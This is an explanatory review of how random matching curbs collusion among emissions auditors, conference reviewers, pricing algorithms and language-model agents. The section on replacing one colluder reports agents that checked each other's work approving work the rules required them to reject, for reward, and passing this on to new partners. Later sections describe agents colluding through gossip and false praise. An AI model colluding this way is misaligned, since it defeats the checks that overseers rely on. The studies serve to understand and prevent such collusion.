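Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they choose and pay. The rules prevented an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, but this did little to discourage leniency, because the plant also chose the next auditor. An auditor known for favourable reports could expect work from other plants, so reputation sustained collusion even though the pairs changed.

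Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample consisted of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, about half of which they randomly assigned to new rules:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, less than the estimated cost of doing the measurements properly.
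- Independent engineers repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old rules, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. The new rules made false reports of compliance about 80 percent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

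The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters cut their emissions. A few extremely high readings from plants under the old rules account for part of this difference. Capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, depending on the cap.

Duflo and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of the other changes, because all the treated plants received the whole package. Pay for accuracy began a year later than the rest, and reported pollution in the treated plants then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This comparison over time is weaker evidence than the main experiment, but it suggests that random assignment did not cause the whole improvement.

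The parts also depend on each other. Without the repeat measurements, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor. If plants could choose their auditors, lenient auditors would still win business despite the checks. If the fee did not cover the work, even a randomly chosen auditor would have a reason to invent the readings. The experiment therefore supports random assignment combined with the other measures, but does not show what random assignment would achieve alone.

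The new rules added about 21,000 rupees per audit in fees, plus the cost of the repeat measurements. But much of the higher fee paid for work that auditors had often skipped under the old rules.

### Reviewers who trade favours

Large computer science conferences use software to match thousands of papers with reviewers. The software scores how well each reviewer is likely to assess each paper, based on their subject areas and the reviewer's past work and bids (requests to review particular papers). One standard method, according to *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023), is to choose the assignment with the highest total score. Since many reviewers also submit papers, two of them can bid on each other's work and agree to give it high marks.

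Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, report that reviewers now look for partners among strangers on public social platforms. In a single conference, such a deal should fail. A reviewer who has received the partner's paper gains nothing by inflating its score, because the reviewer's own paper depends on what the partner writes. But major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, authors can see the reviews of their own papers, and the online groups remember who broke a promise. In the model, a pair can keep trading favours if

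**δ ≥ (κ+c_e)/b + c_b/(ρb)**.

The right side is the threshold δ*. Its terms are:

- **b** is the value of receiving one inflated review.
- **κ** is the expected penalty for writing one, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the sanction.
- **c_e** is the extra effort of writing an inflated review that convinces the other reviewers.
- **c_b** is the cost of using a bid on the partner's paper instead of on one the reviewer wants to read.
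- **ρ** is the chance that a collusive bid leads to an assignment.

In each round, a colluder expects to gain ρb and to incur a cost of ρ(κ+c_e) + c_b. Dividing the cost by the gain gives the threshold, (κ+c_e)/b + c_b/(ρb). This is the grim-trigger condition for a fixed pair in different units, with the cost of keeping the bargain as the temptation to defect. The first term does not contain ρ because a lower ρ reduces the inflated reviews received and written in the same proportion. The second term rises as ρ falls because colluders incur the bidding cost c_b even when a bid fails.

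Random assignment lowers ρ. In Xing and Brian's simulated conference, with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, it reduced ρ from 0.673 to 0.311 for the most effective bidding strategy. Suppose that the expected penalty is 0.1b and a bid costs 0.02b. With Xing and Brian's values for the effort of writing a review, the threshold is:

| How the colluder produces the review | Effort c_e | δ* without the draw (ρ = 0.673) | δ* with the draw (ρ = 0.311) |
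|---|---|---|---|
| **Writes it by hand** | 0.40b | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| **Uses a language model** | 0.08b | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| **Submits a draft by the paper's authors** | 0 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The draw raises the threshold by only about 0.03, while using a language model lowers it by 0.32. Xing and Brian assume a δ of 0.85 between conferences, well above every value in the table. To raise the threshold to 0.85, the draw would have to reduce ρ to about 0.06 for handwritten reviews and 0.03 for machine-assisted ones. In their simulated population, whose members differ in patience and in how much they value a good review, making reviews easier to write raises the share who can sustain collusion from 68 to 92 percent.

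### Hiding who kept the bargain

The draw may do more to prevent collusion by making it harder for partners to monitor each other. The formula for δ* assumes that a colluder immediately notices when the partner has not bid. In practice, bids are secret, so a colluder can't tell whether a partner who wasn't assigned the paper failed to bid or bid and lost.

Colluders therefore have to tolerate some failures. Suppose they end the partnership after k conferences in a row at which the partner was not assigned their paper. A partner who secretly stops bidding can benefit for k conferences before the punishment begins, so the rule deters this only if δ^k ≥ δ*. But k must also be large enough to protect unlucky partners, because a partner who bids as agreed still fails k times in a row with probability (1−ρ)^k.

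To keep this chance below 10 percent, colluders need a k of at least 3 without the draw and 7 with it. In Xing and Brian's example, δ* is about 0.41 with the draw and a k above 5 no longer deters cheating, so no value of k meets both requirements. Xing and Brian therefore advise conferences to publish their limit on each pair's chance of being matched, so that colluders know how little they can infer from a missing assignment.

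Reviews that take little effort to write can undo this effect too. In the table's row for language models, δ* with the draw is only 0.24, and a k of 7 or 8 satisfies both requirements. The calculation is somewhat too favourable to colluders, since it ignores the value they lose when bad luck ends a partnership. It also relies on simulated values of ρ, because no conference publishes its bids.

### Expertise and small specialist pools

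Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues proposed the method behind these figures in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020). The organisers cap the probability that any reviewer receives any particular paper. The software finds the probabilities that give the best expected match within this limit, then draws the assignment from them. The conference platform OpenReview has offered the method since 2021, and the AAAI conferences on artificial intelligence used it in 2022 and 2023, according to *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023).

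Random assignment means that papers do not always go to the most suitable reviewers. Xing and Brian cite a loss of 5 to 15 percent in match quality from the original study. In their own simulation, with a limit of 0.35, reviewers who did not collude lost only 3.2 percent. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* explains that conferences can also use the random variation to estimate how well other assignment rules would have worked, without running a separate trial.

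Losses in specialist fields can be much larger than the average. Suppose a paper needs one review and the three best candidates have match scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If each reviewer's probability of assignment is limited to 0.35, the expected score is 0.805, about 11 percent below the best. If only one specialist scores 0.9 and everyone else scores 0.3, the expected score falls to 0.51, a loss of 43 percent.

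A small pool also limits the protection the draw can provide. If a paper needs three reviews and only nine people are qualified to write them, each has on average a one in three chance of being assigned the paper, even without bidding. That is slightly higher than the 0.311 that colluders achieved under the draw in the simulation. Reducing the chance to 0.06 would require about 50 qualified reviewers for every paper. In a field with fewer experts, the organisers can reach that number only by including people who know less about the subject.

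## Pricing algorithms and language-model agents

Firms that let software set their prices may overcharge without anyone planning it, because programs that learn from their own profits can drift towards high prices together. A marketplace that decides which programs trade with each other could try to prevent this by randomly changing the pairs.

Most studies of the problem use Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. After every round, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the payoff it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, and it does this less often as training goes on.

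In 2020, Calvano and colleagues let pairs of Q-learning pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level without being told to collude. However, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, a 2025 review, reports little evidence that real pricing software widely uses Q-learning.

### A randomised test of who meets whom

In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) used the same kind of market but randomised the matching, which earlier studies of pricing algorithms had kept fixed. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in September 2026, before the main runs.

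Two firms sell similar products that cost 1.00 per unit to make. In each round, they simultaneously choose from 33 prices. If each maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge 1.47, while a single owner of both firms would charge 1.92.

Four agents traded in 16 of these markets at once. Each agent held eight seats and learned from all of them in a single table. In the fixed arm, A always faced B, and C always faced D. In the shuffled arm, the computer re-paired the seats at random at the end of each episode, which lasted 50 rounds on average. Agents could see their rival's last prices in only half of the runs. Some agents could exchange short messages, but these carried no useful information.

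Each agent also contained a small language model, but the table was weighted so heavily that the language model could not change the agent's preferred price. The main results are therefore about Q-learning.

The experiment had 20 pairs of runs, each pairing a run with fixed partners and a run with shuffled partners, of 8,000 rounds each. On a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit, agents that kept the same partner earned an average of 0.27 more over all of training than agents whose partners were shuffled (95 percent interval 0.20 to 0.35). This difference was the primary registered result, and it was positive in all 20 pairs. A second registered test, of whether lasting partners learn to punish price cuts more, was inconclusive.

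An exploratory breakdown shows average profits on the same scale:

| | Same partner throughout | New draw after each episode |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival's prices visible** | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| **Rival's prices hidden** | 0.53 | 0.23 |

Agents that set prices at random would earn 0.38, and only agents with both hidden prices and changing partners earned clearly less. Hiding prices also makes an agent's table smaller, which may account for part of the difference between the two rows.

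### Why punishment does not explain the rise

Under repeated-game theory, the shuffled agents have no reason to compete, because re-pairing them every 50 rounds is far too infrequent to remove the threat of punishment within a pairing. On the scale used for the prisoner's dilemma, the temptation g to undercut the monopoly price in this market is only about 0.65. The agents' discount factor was 0.95 and an episode continued after each round with probability 0.98, so δs was about 0.93. At that value, the threat of punishment can deter temptations of up to about 13.

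When prices are hidden, agents cannot see a price cut and so cannot retaliate, which leaves random matching no threat of retaliation to remove. Yet lasting partners raised profits at least as much in these runs as when prices were visible. In an exploratory check, a price cut of four steps would have immediately raised the agent's profit, with no response from the rival, in 80 percent of the tests on lasting pairs. Their high prices were therefore mostly not an equilibrium, because the agents had not learned that they could earn more by cutting them.

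Arslan and colleagues' candidate explanation is spontaneous coupling, a term from Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022). Suppose two programs are colluding in a prisoner's dilemma. Each has learned that colluding yields 1, because the other has been colluding too. If one starts to compete, colluding becomes unprofitable for the other, which soon switches as well. Each then learns that competing yields 0, because the other is competing too. Meanwhile they rarely try colluding, so they keep their old estimate of 1 for it, and eventually both go back to colluding.

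A program would always earn more by competing if its partner's action stayed the same. But the two programs tend to change their behaviour together, so each ends up comparing the payoff when both collude with the payoff when both compete. This shared error in their estimates keeps prices high without either program having to threaten, reward or even observe the other. The error depends on the two programs learning from the same encounters.

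The error disappears if a program updates its estimates for all actions after each round, using the payoff each would have earned against the partner's actual choice. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), Banchio and Mantegazza proved that updating this way prevents collusion.

### How many partners are enough

Arslan and colleagues then ran a plain Q-learning program, without the language model, in the same market. The effect of lasting partners appeared again in all 25 further sets of runs, averaging 0.31. All of these results are exploratory.

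They also varied how much the matching changed:

- Agents with one permanent partner earned 0.23 more than agents with full rematching, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.33.
- Agents with about three permanent partners earned only 0.05 more, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.17.
- Re-pairing with a probability of just 0.25 at the end of each episode reduced profits as much as re-pairing every time. With visible prices, profits fell from 0.68 to 0.40, compared with 0.42 under full rematching.

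At a probability of 0.25, a pairing still lasts about 200 rounds on average, but each agent has eight seats, so it soon faces several partners at once. The number of partners therefore seems to matter more than how long each pairing lasts. The evidence is limited because the comparison with three partners came from an unplanned variant, and its interval is too wide to show that three partners work as well as full rematching.

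If coupling is the cause, shuffling should have no effect when there are only two agents, since neither can get a new partner, and it had none. Shuffling also had no effect when the program updated all its estimates at once, although profits stayed further above the competitive level than Arslan and colleagues had predicted.

Other evidence is less clear. The tables of lasting partners became more similar than those of agents that never met, as coupling would predict. But with hidden prices, about half of the similarity in the plain program's tables also appeared between agents that had never met. An agent with several partners may also become more competitive just by learning the best response to their average behaviour. Arslan and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with coupling but do not establish it.

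### An effect that fades when prices are visible

The benefit of shuffling depends on how long the agents train. The table shows how much more lasting partners earned than shuffled ones, all from exploratory analyses:

| | Prices visible | Prices hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Average over 8,000 rounds** | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| **At the end of 8,000 rounds** | 0.15 (−0.13 to 0.46) | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) |
| **After a million rounds, the agents' own table** | 0.08 | 0.59 |
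| **After a million rounds, the plain program** | 0.22 | 0.77 |

When prices were visible, much of the effect of shuffling partners was to delay high prices. Given enough time, shuffled agents reached high prices too, and after a million rounds they often responded to a forced price cut in a way that looked like punishment. When prices were hidden, shuffled agents ended up close to competitive prices, while agents with lasting partners kept their prices high.

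An operator who re-pairs learning programs but publishes every price may therefore only delay collusion. The length of the delay depends on how fast the programs learn. At one price change per hour, 8,000 rounds would take 11 months and a million rounds more than a century, but programs that train in simulation or change prices every second would complete them much sooner.

### Meeting a new rival after training

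Changing partners during training affects what a program learns. Changing them afterwards tests whether the collusion it has learned also works with a stranger.

In an early test of this, *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) trained pairs of Q-learning programs until they reached 70 to 87 percent of the possible gain from collusion, then stopped the learning and matched programs from different pairs. Profits fell to the competitive level on average, even when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same high price. Programs allowed to keep learning eventually regained a fairly high level of collusion, but this took so long that Eschenbaum and colleagues thought it unlikely to be feasible in a real market.

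Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) find the same collapse on a larger scale in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs and then drew 2,000 new pairings from them at random. The average price fell from 67 percent to 13 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They also describe an earlier experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which the algorithms kept learning after being rematched. Profit gains fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent and then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

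Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also doubt that the original pairs were punishing each other. When they forced one program to cut its price for a round, its partner cut its price too, and both later returned to their old prices. The cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, so the response looks like a working punishment. But a forced price increase led to the same response. A program that had planned its prices optimally against its partner could also have earned 17.5 percent more on average, but the trained programs never tried such plans.

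The programs were no better at responding to a real threat. When paired with a scripted partner that played grim trigger, 77 percent of them undercut it within four rounds and permanently lost its cooperation.

High prices can also persist after a change of partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that programs whose table contained only their own last price did just as well against strangers as in training. Arslan and colleagues found something similar in a registered test that swapped the partners of trained agents. Profits fell by 0.18 overall, but in an exploratory breakdown the loss was 0.33 with visible prices and only 0.02 with hidden ones. A program that cannot react to its rival has no learned reactions for a new rival to disrupt. Hiding prices therefore makes rematching more effective during training but can make it useless afterward.

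Eschenbaum and colleagues worry that firms could exploit this by agreeing on how to design their algorithms instead of on prices. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, also see the design stage as the main risk. In their simulations, designers who each tuned a Q-learning program to maximise their own profit reached prices only slightly above the competitive level. Prices were highly collusive only when designers chose their settings jointly.

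### Language models that set prices

Arslan and colleagues also let untrained language models choose prices directly. Each model read its last 30 rounds and was told to maximise long-run profit. Some kept the same partner for 500 rounds, while others were re-paired among four agents every round. These experiments are exploratory too. Average profits in the last 100 rounds, on the same scale from 0 to 1, were:

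| Model | Rival's price in the prompt? | Same partner | New draw every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, repeated | No | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | No | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, repeated | Yes | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Yes | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 2 7B | No | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Rematching had a large effect on the Qwen models when the prompt left out the rival's price. With the price included, the effect on the 7B model disappeared when Arslan and colleagues repeated the experiment. The Mistral and OLMo models charged high prices whoever they faced, so rematching did not affect them.

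Even in the runs that left out the rival's price, a model could have worked it out from its own sales, so these runs cannot rule out punishment the way the Q-learning runs can. Part of the effect also came from the mix of rivals in a re-paired model's history. When the prompt showed only rounds with the current rival, profits in the repeated 7B experiment rose from 0.04 to 0.25, closing about half of the gap to lasting partners. All of these were small, older models, and Arslan and colleagues tested them with only one basic prompt, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models available in late 2026.

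### Replacing one colluder

Changing partners did much less to stop collusion in an October 2026 experiment with newer language models, reported in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026). Pairs of agents checked each other's work. The rules required the agents to reject the work, but they usually earned more by approving it. Once a pair began approving each other's work, Cahyono saved its history and continued from that point under different conditions. In some runs, a new agent with no memory replaced one colluder.

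| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward continues, one colluder replaced: collusion returns** | 15 of 30 runs | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| **Reward continues, both replaced: collusion returns** | 2 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| **Reward stops, one replaced: work approved by the remaining colluder** | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| **Reward stops, one replaced: work approved by the newcomer** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

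While the reward lasted, collusion often returned within five episodes. The newcomer always began by rejecting the other agent's work but often learned from the reward to approve it, and the remaining colluder was already approving the newcomer's work. Collusion also returned in 69 of the 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

Without the reward, newcomers never joined in, so the pair no longer colluded, but the remaining colluder still approved much of the work it should have rejected. When both agents kept their memories, most pairs continued to collude even after learning that the reward had stopped. Wiping both memories at that point ended collusion in all 45 saved histories. But when the reward remained, the DeepSeek agents started colluding again in every run, even with both memories wiped.

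The Q-learning programs had learned prices that worked with one particular partner, whereas Cahyono's agents had learned that they could ignore the rule, and they kept ignoring it with the next partner. Replacing one agent at a time may therefore preserve the behaviour it is meant to remove. The experiment with emissions inspectors is consistent with this, since only complete rotation made reports significantly more truthful.

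### Records and gossip

Language models also respond to information about strangers, which theory identifies as a way to sustain collusion despite random matching. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1. In the repeated versions, the game continued after each round with probability 0.8, and the models saw what had happened in the last three rounds. On a scale where 0 means that everyone competes and 1 that everyone cooperates, average payoffs were:

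| | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| **Single encounter** | 0.07 |
| **Repeated game with the same partner** | 0.59 |
| **New partner each round, with a record of the partner's past encounters** | 0.32 |
| **The same, with records of past partners' encounters as well** | 0.23 |

Records restored some cooperation, but only about half as much as a fixed partner did. The longer records did no better than the simple ones, although in theory they should make it easier to tell cheating from justified punishment. The difference between them was small compared with the variation across games. Tewolde and colleagues did not test a repeated game with changing partners and no records, so their results do not show exactly how much the records contributed.

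The models used the records poorly. They mostly competed with partners who had competed in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so a good record brought little benefit.

Gossip had a much stronger effect in an experiment reported in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In each round, one agent in a random pair could accept a loss to give the other a larger benefit. No two agents met more than once, so none could directly repay a favour or take revenge. Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped, and the other two helped 8 and 36 percent of the time. When recipients could post a message about their partner for everyone to read, helping rose to between 60 and 100 percent, and above 90 percent for five of the models.

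When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a one or a zero and did not say which was good, cooperation fell sharply. Even when they explained the code, several models cooperated less than with full messages. Free text let agents explain what they considered acceptable, which may be one reason gossip worked better here than records did in *CoopEval*, though the games and models also differed.

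In one test, two agents never helped anyone, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than these two, partly because they compared the messages with their own experience. Sellers could use the same kind of public comments to keep prices high, so an operator who relies on random matching has reason to be careful about what participants can post about each other.

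### Proposed safeguards that remain untested

In the survey *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (January 2026) suggest that operators limit agents to one-shot interactions, give them pseudonyms that change over time, rotate their partners and shuffle them across groups. They also suggest bringing in newcomers regularly and using models from different developers. The survey does not test any of these measures.

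Later experiments by Arslan and colleagues support changing partners during training, at least for Q-learning programs that cannot see their rivals' prices. None of the studies described here tested changing pseudonyms. Idowu and colleagues expect newcomers who have not learned to collude to destabilise a cartel, but in Cahyono's experiment the newcomer often changed its behaviour instead, even when it was a different model.
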